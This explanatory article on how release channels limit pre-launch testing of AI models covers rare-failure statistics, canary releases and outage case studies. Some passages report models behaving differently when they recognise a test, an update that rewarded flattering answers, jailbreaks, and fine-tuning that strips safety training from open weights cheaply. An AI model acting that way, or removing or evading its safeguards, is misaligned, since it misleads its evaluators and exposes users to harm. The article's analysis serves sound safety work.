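# How a model's release channel limits what can be tested before people use it

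## Release channels and what testing can show before launch

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus the software that runs it. A release channel is the way the model reaches users. A developer can post the file for anyone to download, or keep it on its own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. It can also admit people from a waitlist, give the model to a few approved partners, or build it into a search engine or phone that hundreds of millions of people already use. A developer can release the same weights through any of these channels, and often uses several in turn.

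The release channel determines how many people use the model on the first day, what other software surrounds it, and whether the developer can withdraw it. Exposure means any contact between the model's behaviour and people or systems outside the developer's test environment. Pre-deployment evaluation is testing done before outside users have access. When software engineers launch changes they cannot fully test, they mostly widen access slowly and monitor the results. This practice is a useful standard for judging the AI launches of 2020 to 2026.

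### Where the classification comes from

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) provides the usual starting point, a six-level scale based on five years of public releases. The levels are fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. Google's image generator Imagen was fully closed because nobody outside the company could use it. ChatGPT was hosted, meaning that people typed into a web page and OpenAI ran the model. GPT-3 was available through an API. BLOOM, a language model that a volunteer research community built in public, was fully open, with all its components released. More open releases are easier for outsiders to audit but harder to control.

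Two years later, *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separated release from access. Release is whether a component is available, and access is whether a given person can use it. For example, anyone can download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running it even at reduced numerical precision takes at least eight data-centre graphics processors, which cost about $200,000, not including servers. A free chat page for a model that can't be downloaded may reach far more people on its first day than a downloadable model of that size.

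Other bodies classify release channels differently. The Partnership on AI, in *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, uses four types (open access, restricted API and hosted access, closed development, research release) and recommends practices for each. European law mostly does not distinguish between channels. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is on the market once it is first made available in the Union, whether by API, download, cloud service or integration into an application. The law firm Freshfields lists further examples from the Commission, including physical copies and mobile apps.

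Solaiman's scale measures how much of a system outsiders can access. It places a small new chatbot close to the AI answers in a major search engine, because both are hosted. They differ greatly for testing, though, because the chatbot starts with no users while the search engine already has a very large audience. The channels below are therefore divided by audience as well as by openness.

### The channels

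A standalone release puts a model in front of the public outside any established product. The developer may release downloadable weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b, or a new public demo or app, as Meta did with its language model Galactica. Both forms reach people in a similar way, but weights can't be withdrawn once people have downloaded them. A demo can be, and Meta took Galactica's down within three days, after members of the public pointed out risks such as disinformation.

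In an API release, the model stays on the provider's or a cloud partner's servers and outside developers build on it. OpenAI released GPT-3 this way in 2020, at first for queries only. The provider can see requests, limit their rate and cut off an account, but before launch it cannot see the products customers will build.

With a waitlist, people apply and the provider admits them in batches, as Microsoft did with Bing chat in 2023. This caps the number of early users but does little to make them resemble later ones, since most people who join a waitlist for a new chatbot want to play with it.

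Release to approved partners restricts access further, because the provider chooses each user individually. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations this way in 2026. The provider learns a lot about a few kinds of serious work but very little about how other people would use the model.

The last channel is the incumbent product, an established product that a company adds a model to, such as Google Search with its AI answers. Most people who encounter the model did not ask for it, and the company can turn it on for all of them at once.

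Staged rollout, which widens access in steps with a decision before each, is one of Solaiman's six levels, but it is more useful to treat it as a schedule that a developer can apply to almost any channel. OpenAI staged GPT-2 by size, releasing four successively larger versions over nine months in 2019. Stability AI tried to stage its image generator Stable Diffusion by channel, with a hosted version first and the weights later, but someone leaked the weights after 12 days. Gating has the same weakness when approved users receive the weights themselves because, as Solaiman notes, a developer cannot fully monitor whether they pass them on.

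### What each kind of test can find

Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They are easy to repeat and allow comparison between models, so they are good at showing when a known fault has become worse since the last version. Some measure dangerous abilities directly, such as help with cyberattacks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies and governments rely partly on such tests for highly consequential release decisions, even though the tests vary widely in quality. Scores eventually bunch so close to the top that a benchmark can't distinguish between models. A fixed set of tasks also doesn't cover new uses. In addition, models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and behave differently than they would in real use.

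Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make the model misbehave. Unlike a benchmark, a red team can adapt to the system it is testing, so it is better at finding worst cases such as jailbreaks (ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards), malicious uses and odd failures that nobody had written a test for. The results depend heavily on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they get and whether the model has tools. Researchers have questioned whether the results are reproducible at all. Failing to find a flaw is also much weaker evidence than finding one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns against treating an absence of identified risks as a sign of low risk, particularly where the team had limited access or resources.

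In expert trials, specialists can spot a wrong drug dose or a broken legal citation that an automatic scorer would miss, but these trials are slow and small. Field tests observe the system in a real working setting. They are the only tests on this list that can show what people actually do with a model, and because people must use the model in them, they already involve some exposure before launch.

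The system a developer tests may also differ from the one people use. Many products wrap the model in a scaffold, software that gives it tools and documents and runs it through many steps. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can shift by about 5 to 20 percentage points between response formats, and that the shift cannot be predicted from one format alone. Tests of the bare model through its API therefore give an inaccurate picture of the agents that customers build from it. Guidance from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI-testing institutes, excludes red teaming, and it also excludes tests of agents because agents raise extra problems of reliability, scaffold design and containment. Even for plain benchmarks, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices as "only beginning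 to emerge".

The release channel also affects what is being tested. A company that hosts its model can test the whole system that people will use, including the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message) and any safety classifier (a smaller model that blocks some requests or answers). A company that releases open weights can't count on that system staying intact after download. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who holds the weights can trivially switch off external filters, and can also retrain the model to remove the safeguards inside it. A good test of an open model therefore also covers modified versions that others could make later, and the Partnership on AI recommends that red teams try such retraining before an open release.

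### Rollback and mitigation

When a fault appears after launch, a provider can either return users to the previous version (rollback) or limit the harm while the new version stays in place (mitigation). Mitigations include editing the system prompt, adding a filter and capping usage.

The difference between a rollback and a mitigation matters most when nobody yet understands the fault. A rollback removes everything the new version changed, including faults nobody has found, while a mitigation deals only with an identified fault and is itself a change with side effects. In Solaiman's example, filters that block socially sensitive topics can end up blocking every mention of whole identity groups.

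A developer can roll back a model only if it has an earlier version to return to and controls the copies in use. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases on this point. OpenAI ran GPT-4o on its own servers, so when an April 2025 update caused problems, it could restore an earlier version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, which by their count people were downloading from the hosting site Hugging Face more than three million times a month. A developer of open weights can publish a corrected model, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the correction works only where downstream users choose to adopt it. A brand-new demo falls between these cases because the developer can withdraw it, as Meta did with Galactica, but has no earlier version to restore.

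Neither remedy undoes harm that has already happened. If a model has given someone bad medical advice or deleted their files, restoring last week's version does not help that person. The amount of harm done before a remedy is applied depends on how often the fault occurs and how many people are using the model. Simple arithmetic shows that testing gives a poor estimate of how often the fault occurs.

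### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a fault occurs with probability p on each use, independently of other uses. The chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. After launch, N uses produce about Np failures.

Now turn the problem round. A developer has run n tests, all clean, and wants to know how bad the true rate could still be. The usual convention is to take the largest p at which a clean run would still happen 5% of the time:

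(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is p ≈ 3/n. Drug-safety researchers call this the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. They have the same problem, because a side effect that never appeared in a trial of a thousand patients may well appear in a million.

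If a model completes ten thousand test prompts without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. At a billion uses a day, a failure rate within that bound could still mean up to 300,000 failures a day.

The table shows this bound alongside the chance of catching a particular fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses. At a billion uses a day, that fault would occur about 10,000 times daily.

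| Clean tests (n) | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the bound allows, at a billion uses | Chance that n tests reveal a 1-in-100,000 fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 30 million | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3,000 | over 99.99% |

The bound is an upper limit, and the true rate could be anywhere below it, including zero. But if a fault occurs once in 100,000 uses, ten thousand tests have about a 90% chance of missing it. After launch, how often the fault appears depends on the release channel. It would appear about once every five days in a partner preview with 20,000 uses a day, and several times a minute in a large search engine.

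How much this matters depends on the fault. Ten thousand badly formatted tables a day are a nuisance, but even one set of usable instructions for making a poison may be too many. For a fault that serious, the relevant quantity is the chance of at least one failure across the whole deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) covers the realistic case where each query has its own probability p_i of producing the bad output. The chance of at least one failure is then 1 − ∏(1 − p_i), or one minus the product of each query's probability of not producing it. This work, done at Anthropic, starts from the mismatch in the table between evaluation sets, which typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, and deployed models, which handle billions a day.

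The researchers also found a partial way round this problem. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a prompt that the model refuses once may succeed on the five-hundredth try. They therefore measured each prompt's probability p of eliciting the bad output, rather than recording pass or fail, and converted it to a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest-scoring prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small test set and extended it to estimate the worst prompt in a much larger one. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the results for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Such forecasts are useful to a developer whose tests would otherwise show only passes, but the margin of error is wide, and the method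 assumes that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same distribution.

### Why test prompts are a poor sample of real use

The rule of three needs the same assumption, which is false in practice. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give three reasons from their experience at OpenAI. Test suites are too narrow to cover everything people do with a model. The people who build the suites choose or write prompts because they are hard, severe or adversarial. And models sometimes infer that they are being evaluated and behave differently as a result.

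Narrow test coverage weakens the bound the most. Suppose 1% of real use is of a kind missing from the test suite, such as long conversations in a language nobody tested. Ten thousand tests without a failure put no limit on the failure rate within that 1%. In the worst case all of it fails, so the upper bound on the overall failure rate rises from 0.03% to slightly over 1%. At a billion uses a day, the bound rises from 300,000 failures a day to about ten million. Running more of the same tests would not bring the overall rate's bound below 1%.

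The assumption that test prompts are independent also fails. If a team generates its ten thousand prompts from a hundred templates, and the model treats all the variants of a template alike, the effective sample size is closer to 100 and the bound is closer to 3%. The bound also doubles if a grader catches only half of the bad answers. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says medical reviewers faced with a report of no adverse events should ask how thorough the detection was, and the same applies to model tests.

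Deliberately difficult prompts can make a test result stronger than the formula suggests, if the fault is one the testers had in mind. A model that withstands ten thousand serious attempts to extract a recipe for a poison will probably not volunteer one to someone asking about something else. But such prompts are a poor guide to how common a fault will be. OpenAI keeps a set of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues checked whether scores on it predicted which kinds of disallowed content would become more or less frequent after a launch. Among categories whose real rate changed by at least half, the predicted direction was right 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

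The hard prompts provide almost no information about faults that nobody anticipated, and for those faults the 3/n bound is too optimistic by an unknown amount. Better samples have to come from actual use. Developers can either serve the new version to a small share of live traffic, as in a canary release, or replay past conversations with the unreleased model.

### Five questions for every launch

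Companies describe their launches in very different ways, and a comparison needs the same facts about each. Five questions supply them.

1. Who could use the model on the first day? The answer gives a rough size for N, and also shows whether the first users resembled the later ones.
2. What had the developer tested? The kind of test matters at least as much as the number, as does whether the testers had the finished product or only the bare model.
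3. What did the tests miss? A fault can slip through because it was too rare for the sample, or because nobody tested that kind of use. Sometimes the tests did pick it up and the company launched anyway, which is a failure of a different sort.
4. How and when did someone notice the fault? It may have been the developer's own monitoring, a user, a journalist or an outside researcher. The delay matters because failures accumulate at a rate of Np for every day's worth of use.
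5. What could the developer reverse? It may have had a rollback available, or only a mitigation, or a withdrawal, or with downloaded weights nothing that reached the copies already in use.

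## Canary releases and feature flags, and three outages that tested them

In a canary release, engineers send a small share of live traffic to a new version of a program and compare it with the old version before releasing it more widely. The name comes from the caged canaries that coal miners carried because gas overcame the birds first. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's *Site Reliability Workbook*, is the usual reference. It argues that some defects will get through testing because a test environment never matches the live service exactly, and that releasing a new version everywhere at once exposes every user to them. At Google, most incidents start with someone pushing out new code or new settings.

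### The steps of a canary release

1. Engineers route a share of traffic, say 5%, to the new version (the canary) and leave the rest on the old one (the control). For a chatbot it is better to assign people than single requests. The canary's reply may change what the user sends next, and if that message goes to the control, the comparison is muddied.
2. Monitoring records the same metrics for both groups over the same hours. In Google's worked example the new version fails 20% of requests and receives 5% of traffic, so the service as a whole shows an error rate of only 1%, which could pass for noise. Split by version, the fault is plain. Comparing this week with last week is a poor substitute, because people use a service differently at weekends.
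3. The engineers wait until the canary has handled a representative sample. A canary that runs only at night can miss faults that appear under heavy load.
4. They compare the difference between the groups with a threshold. If it is too strict, false alarms pile up and people start to ignore them, and if it is too loose, bad releases pass. Google recommends a dozen metrics at most, chosen for how well they indicate problems that users would notice.
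5. If the canary looks healthy, the engineers give it more traffic and repeat the comparison. If it doesn't, they send its users back to the old version. The first stage is small and looks for crashes and failed requests, and later stages can pick up subtler changes.

The navigation app Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those that users would notice (Davidovich and Chamley, *Canary analysis*).

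### Feature flags

A feature flag is a switch that turns a function on or off for chosen users without shipping new software. Engineers can use it to ship new code before activating it. They then turn the code on for their own staff, for 1% of users, for 10%, and eventually for everyone.

A common way to choose the users is to run each account's identifier through a hash function, which turns it into a number from 0 to 99. If the flag is on for numbers below 5, about 5% of users get the feature. Each account gets the same number on every visit, so nobody switches between versions, and raising the limit to 10 adds people without removing any.

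Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* lists the ability to revert each change independently and immediately among the usual requirements for a flag system. Flags are especially useful on phones. If an app ships with a new function turned off, the company can turn it on from its servers, and turn it off again if something goes wrong. Without a flag, the company has to publish a new version and get it onto everyone's phone. AI features that arrive in device updates have the same problem.

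With a hosted model, a flag can determine which model answers a given user or which system prompt goes before the conversation. But a provider can run a proper canary only if it controls who gets which version, has an old version to compare with, and receives data from both groups. An established hosted product meets all three conditions, while a new demo has no old version. With open weights, the people who download the file choose the version, and the developer usually gets no data back. A waitlist is somewhere in between. Google counts invite systems as a kind of gradual rollout, but people who ask for early access are not a random sample, so comparing them with everyone else gives only weak evidence.

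### How many conversations a canary needs

Suppose 0.10% of a chatbot's conversations contain a serious fault, such as a dangerous drug dose, and a new model raises the rate to 0.15%. The canary has to be large enough to tell this rise from chance. For two groups of equal size, the standard formula for the number of conversations in each is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

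Here p₁ is the old rate and p₂ the new one. Setting z₁ = 1.96 holds the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the two versions are equally good. Setting z₂ = 0.84 gives 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The first factor is then 2.80² = 7.84, and the bracket is 0.000999 + 0.001498 = 0.002497. The denominator is 0.0005² = 0.00000025. So

n = 7.84 × 0.002497 / 0.00000025 ≈ 78,000

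The formula treats conversations as independent. If a few heavy users supply many of them, the canary needs more.

The table applies the formula to faults of different sizes. It assumes a service with 10 million conversations a day and a canary that receives 1% of them.

| Change in the fault rate | Conversations needed in each group | Time for the canary to collect them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10% to 20% | about 30 | under a minute |
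| 0.10% to 0.20% | 24,000 | 6 hours |
| 0.10% to 0.15% | 78,000 | 19 hours |
| 0.10% to 0.11% | 1.6 million | 16 days |
| 0.001% to 0.002% | 2.4 million | 24 days |

A broken release like the one in Google's example is obvious almost at once, but a rare fault that doubles in frequency takes more than three weeks to confirm. By then, many companies will want to ship the next version. Watching more metrics makes the wait longer. With a dozen independent metrics, each tested at the 5% level, a good release has a 46% chance of setting off at least one alarm, so engineers have to use stricter thresholds, which require larger samples.

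### How many people a canary exposes

The number of people who encounter a fault-prone version before the provider removes it is

people exposed = canary share × traffic × detection time

Traffic is the number of people who use the service per day, and detection time runs from the start of the canary until the provider notices the fault and acts. The formula also works if traffic is measured in conversations. In the 0.15% example, 1% of 10 million conversations a day for 0.78 days (about 19 hours) comes to 78,000. About 117 of those conversations contain the fault, 39 more than the old model would have produced. If the new model had gone to everyone for the same period, it would have handled 7.8 million conversations, and about 11,700 would have contained the fault.

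A full launch would collect 78,000 conversations much sooner, in about 11 minutes. But it would have no control group, only figures from before the launch, and a rise of 0.05 percentage points is hard to distinguish from ordinary day-to-day variation.

Making the canary smaller doesn't always reduce exposure. A 0.1% canary in the same example would need nearly eight days and still expose the 78,000 conversations the test requires. A smaller share does help when the delay doesn't depend on sample size, such as when the provider learns of the fault from a complaint that takes two days to reach the right person. It helps most with faults that are immediately obvious and hard to repair.

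### Three outages

Before their large outages of 2024 and 2025, CrowdStrike, Google and Cloudflare all released code in stages. In each case the trigger was a file of settings or data that skipped those stages.

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs partly in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 it sent out new threat-detection settings. They required a 21st input value, but the software supplied only 20, so it read past the end of the list and crashed the computer. The company withdrew the settings at 05:27, 78 minutes later, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of affected devices at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many belonged to organisations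 that run critical services. In a letter to the company, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2024) mentioned emergency call centres and cited reports that the repair could take millions of hours of manual labour.

Withdrawing the file did not fix computers that had already crashed. Someone had to start each one in safe mode and delete the file (GeekWire). Automated repair methods became available on 22 July, according to *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (2024), CrowdStrike's account to Congress. About 97% of the Windows installations were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, ten days after the faulty release, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024).

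CrowdStrike had tested the feature with 12 automated test cases and a separate stress test, according to its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The test cases all had a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything, in the 21st field, so the software never tried to read the missing value. Four earlier releases of such settings had worked in production, partly for the same reason. The program that checked new settings before release was written on the assumption that the software would supply 21 values.

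New versions of the software itself went first to CrowdStrike's own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. Settings files went straight to everyone because the company wanted to respond quickly to new attacks. According to the exposure formula, if CrowdStrike had sent the faulty file to 1% of machines and taken the same 78 minutes to react, about 85,000 computers would have crashed. The real number would probably have been lower, since a crash is hard to overlook. CrowdStrike now releases settings files in rings and watches each one before moving to the next.

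Google Cloud's outage began with code that had gone unused for two weeks. *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), published by the status tracker Pingoru, reproduces the company's incident report. On 29 May 2025, Google added a new check to Service Control, the system that decides whether a customer's request is within its quota. The code went out region by region without trouble, but no region had a policy that would make it run. On 12 June, at about 10:45 Pacific, someone inserted a policy that contained blank fields. Google's database copied it around the world within seconds. The new code could not handle the blanks, and Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region.

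Google's engineers started working on the problem within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The new check had an emergency off switch, which they finished rolling out within 40 minutes. Smaller regions recovered first. In one large region, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they depended on, and full recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. The outage affected more than 70 Google Cloud products, including the API for Google's Gemini models, as well as Gmail and Google Docs.

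The emergency switch could turn the check off everywhere, but the check had no feature flag to turn it on gradually. Google says a flag would have enabled it for internal projects first, where the fault would have been found. That seems right as long as someone had also tried a policy with blank fields on those projects. The region-by-region rollout had passed because nothing ran the code, and a rollout behind a flag can pass for the same reason if it never receives the inputs that cause the failure.

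Cloudflare's network carries traffic between websites and their visitors. One of the company's services uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a visitor is a bot, based on traits listed in a file. Cloudflare regenerates this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network. Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage of 18 November 2025 to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC, which filled the file with duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 traits, and the software accepted at most 200. The bad file exceeded that limit and crashed the program that handled web traffic.

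Cloudflare was making the database change gradually, which made the fault harder to find. The network received a good or a bad version of the file every five minutes, depending on which part of the database produced it, so it kept recovering and failing. Engineers at first suspected an attack. An automated test had detected trouble at 11:31, but the engineers did not settle on restoring the old file until 13:37. They stopped new files at 14:24 and had the old one in place worldwide by 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06, ending Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019.

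On 5 December, another instant settings change took down 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare already released software to employees first and then to growing percentages of customers, and automatically reversed a release if something looked wrong. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), a new internal system called Snapstone now applies the same steps to settings and data files. If the software can't read a new file, it keeps using the old one.

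The system prompt is a hosted model's closest equivalent to these files. A provider can change it for every user within seconds, and changing one sentence can alter the model's behaviour across all kinds of conversation. A company that stages its new models carefully but edits the prompt for everyone at once has the same gap in its release process that CrowdStrike and Cloudflare had.

### Where models differ from ordinary software

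Part of Cloudflare's outage produced no error messages. Customers on an older version of its traffic software stayed online, but every visitor received a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked bots would have turned away many real people. A canary release monitored only for errors would have passed that version.

Most faults in language models produce a wrong answer that arrives on time, with a success code and no crash. In *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models*, a talk about Microsoft's Azure Copilot, Burns (2025) says that a new model or prompt rarely gives a clear signal that it works or is broken. It makes some responses better and others worse, so the provider has to decide from the overall results whether to revert.

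A canary release requires a metric, and there may not be a good one. Users may well press thumbs-up for a confident answer that is wrong, or for one that flatters them. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had done well in an A/B test, a comparison of two versions on randomly chosen users.

Providers can instead have a second model grade the conversations, but the grader also makes errors. Suppose it catches 80% of the faulty conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. A rise from 0.10% to 0.15% then appears as 1.08% to 1.12%, and the sample needed in each group grows from 78,000 to about 1.1 million. The canary that took 19 hours now takes 11 days, even though the grader is fairly accurate and someone has already thought to look for the fault.

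Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had a long episode of this kind in spring 2026. LeadDev gives the dates of the changes behind it. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to make the tool faster. On 26 March a bug began discarding the model's earlier reasoning mid-session. On 16 April a new line in the system prompt limited the text between tool calls to 25 words, which reduced coding quality. The model weights had not changed, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes.

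Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not tell them from the normal variation in user feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use of the tool initially reproduced the faults. Each change affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a vague general decline. This illustrates why Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time, since overlapping changes contaminate each other's signals. That advice is hard to follow at a company that changes its product several times a week.

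Some harms also take longer to appear than any canary lasts. For systems that process long jobs, such as video encoding, Google advises running the canary for at least the length of one job. For someone who turns to a chatbot every evening for emotional support, the comparable period is months. Each conversation might look fine to a grader while the person gradually withdraws from friends. To detect that, a provider would have to keep each user on the same version for months and measure something about their lives. By then, it would probably have replaced both the canary and the version it was being compared with.

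Canary releases can also miss weaknesses that attackers would find later. If 200 of a service's users are seriously trying to break its safeguards, a random 1% canary will include two of them on average and has a 13% chance of including none. Those included have only a few days to find a weakness, whereas all 200 can keep trying for as long as they like after the full launch. Once one of them publishes a working jailbreak, anybody can copy it. The rate of misuse during the canary is therefore a poor guide to the rate a month later, and a provider still needs red teaming to look for these weaknesses, however well it runs its canaries.

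The reasoning behind canary releases also assumes that each failure does little harm. Google counts failures against an error budget, the amount of failure that a service can have in a given period and still meet its reliability target. When a page fails to load, the user has to try again, and the budget renews in the next period. A footnote in the chapter excludes incidents such as data leaks from this analysis. A model's worst outputs are more like data leaks, because the harm can continue after a rollback. By then, a false claim may be in a published article and faulty code may be running in a customer's product. Where even one failure is too many, as with usable instructions for a poison, a canary release of any size is an unacceptable risk.

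### How quickly a provider can switch a hosted model

A provider can replace a hosted model faster than companies can replace most software. The user's app usually just sends text and displays the reply, so nobody has to install a new model. Google describes blue/green deployment, in which two complete copies of a service run side by side and only one receives traffic. To roll back, the provider points the traffic at the other copy, an option CrowdStrike's customers didn't have. Old and new models can also usually read the same conversation, whereas a new version of an ordinary program may have rewritten a database in a format that the old version can't use.

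Blue/green deployment costs more because it needs twice the hardware, which for a large model means a second set of scarce processors. Suddenly returning to the old version can also overload the infrastructure it runs on, much as the mass restart did in Google Cloud's large region. A well-funded provider can solve both problems.

Fast switching shortens only the last part of the detection time in the exposure formula, from the decision to revert until the last bad answer. Claude Code doesn't get the full benefit even of that, because people install it on their own computers. Anthropic had fixed all three faults as of version 2.1.116 on 20 April, according to InfoQ. The faulty prompt line had lasted four days, and the bug that discarded the model's reasoning 15. Complaints went on for about six weeks, largely because it took so long to work out which changes were responsible.

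## Standalone releases: Galactica, WizardLM-2 and gpt-oss

Meta released its science model Galactica both as a hosted demo and as downloadable weights, so it could take back only the demo.

### Galactica

Meta's Papers with Code team released Galactica in mid-November 2022, after training it on 106 billion tokens (word fragments) of scientific text. Anyone could question it through a public web demo or download its weights, which came in five sizes from 125 million to 120 billion parameters. Meta advertised that it could summarise academic literature, solve maths problems and write encyclopedia articles.

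Scientists tried Galactica on their own subjects and got fluent text with invented content. It credited real researchers with papers that do not exist, according to Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible*. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, found its answers wrong or biased every time, but wrote that they "sounded right and authoritative". Gizmodo mentions a fake study on the benefits of eating crushed glass. The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* describes output with the right buzzwords but the wrong details, such as a mixture of two related algorithms. The demo also returned nothing for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS", probably because of an automatic filter.

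The team had tested Galactica on benchmarks of scientific knowledge, stereotypes and toxicity, and it produced much less toxic text than other large models. The model card, reproduced on Hugging Face's *GALACTICA 120 B* page, warns that the model often hallucinates, or makes things up, and advises against using it in products without safeguards. Testing had therefore found the main fault, and Meta launched the model knowing about it.

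Meta misjudged how people would treat a public page with such ambitious advertising. In VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president of AI research, says that the model hallucinated less than others, but that the gap between expectations and the state of the research was too big. ChatGPT's launch two weeks after Galactica's supports this explanation. ChatGPT made things up too, but OpenAI said so plainly in its announcement, and the product had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months.

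Meta took the demo down on the morning of 17 November. The next day, a Hugging Face employee disabled the widget that let visitors try the largest version on that site, according to the page's edit history (Hugging Face, 2022). Meta deliberately left the weights up, saying in its statement that the models remained available to researchers. People still downloaded the largest version 701 times in the month to late July 2026. Even so, closing the demo probably removed most of the exposure, because few people in 2022 had the hardware to run a model of that size.

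### WizardLM-2

Microsoft did try to withdraw weights in April 2024, after a team at Microsoft Research Asia published a family of models called WizardLM-2. The team had made the largest, with 141 billion parameters, by training Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from the French company Mistral, on further data. The announcement is dated Monday 15 April, although press reports put the release on Tuesday. Within hours of the release, Microsoft deleted the model from GitHub and Hugging Face.

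The team apologised on X on 16 April, as Android Authority reports. Replying to users on Hugging Face from its WizardLM account, the team said it had not released a model for months and did not know the new release process. It had "accidentally missed" the toxicity testing required for all new models, and it promised to run the test quickly and republish the model. Microsoft's rules also required its Deployment Safety Board to approve models before publication, according to an employee whose account appears in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*. Apparently nothing in the upload process enforced that rule, so a team that forgot a step could still publish.

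404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had downloaded the weights and uploaded them again before Microsoft acted. One copy dates from 16 April, according to its file history on Hugging Face. More than two years later, it was still getting 9,808 downloads a month, according to Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B* page. The model's Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone redistribute it, so Microsoft probably had no legal way to remove the copies either.

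The withdrawal also led to a surge of interest in the model from Reddit users who assumed it must be toxic, according to OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers, kept offering WizardLM-2 on its own servers, and that same week it had the testing firm Vijil run the kind of test that Microsoft's team had skipped.

Vijil used 9,900 prompts in nine categories. WizardLM-2 passed 98.3% on average, compared with 89.5% for the Mixtral model it was built on. OctoAI gives an aggregate of 92.9% for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, a popular chat model, but the nine category scores in its table average 98.5%, so WizardLM-2 was about level with that model. WizardLM-2's one weak result was on adversarial attacks, where it failed two prompts out of 50 and the other models failed none. OctoAI was hosting the model and Vijil sells such tests, so both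 had an interest in the results. Still, the model would probably have passed an ordinary toxicity test, and missing that test seems to have done little harm. If Microsoft had instead missed a test for help with biological weapons, and the model had been good at giving it, Microsoft would have had no better way to recall it.

### Testing what others could make of a model

A toxicity test covers the model the developer ships, but not the modified versions that others can make from open weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) describes a case in which a developer evaluates a model A and people then use its derivatives, A₁ to Aₙ. Nobody has to evaluate the derivatives before use, and some would fail the tests that A passed.

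Such a derivative is cheap to make. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small set of new examples, and if those examples show the model complying with harmful requests, it soon stops refusing them. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Another group needed only about a hundred examples. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals, so a company that adapts a model to its own business may remove safeguards without meaning to.

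Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive this treatment, and they often report that their defences withstand thousands of hostile training examples. When other teams attack these defences, the best last for several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues. An attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to break even a defence that lasted for thousands of steps.

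Removing dangerous material from the training data works better in some fields, because fine-tuning can't easily supply the missing knowledge. But a model trained without material on biological threats can still answer questions about them when someone gives it a textbook or paper containing the answer. Results also vary with the method, and one attempt at filtering for gpt-oss made little difference.

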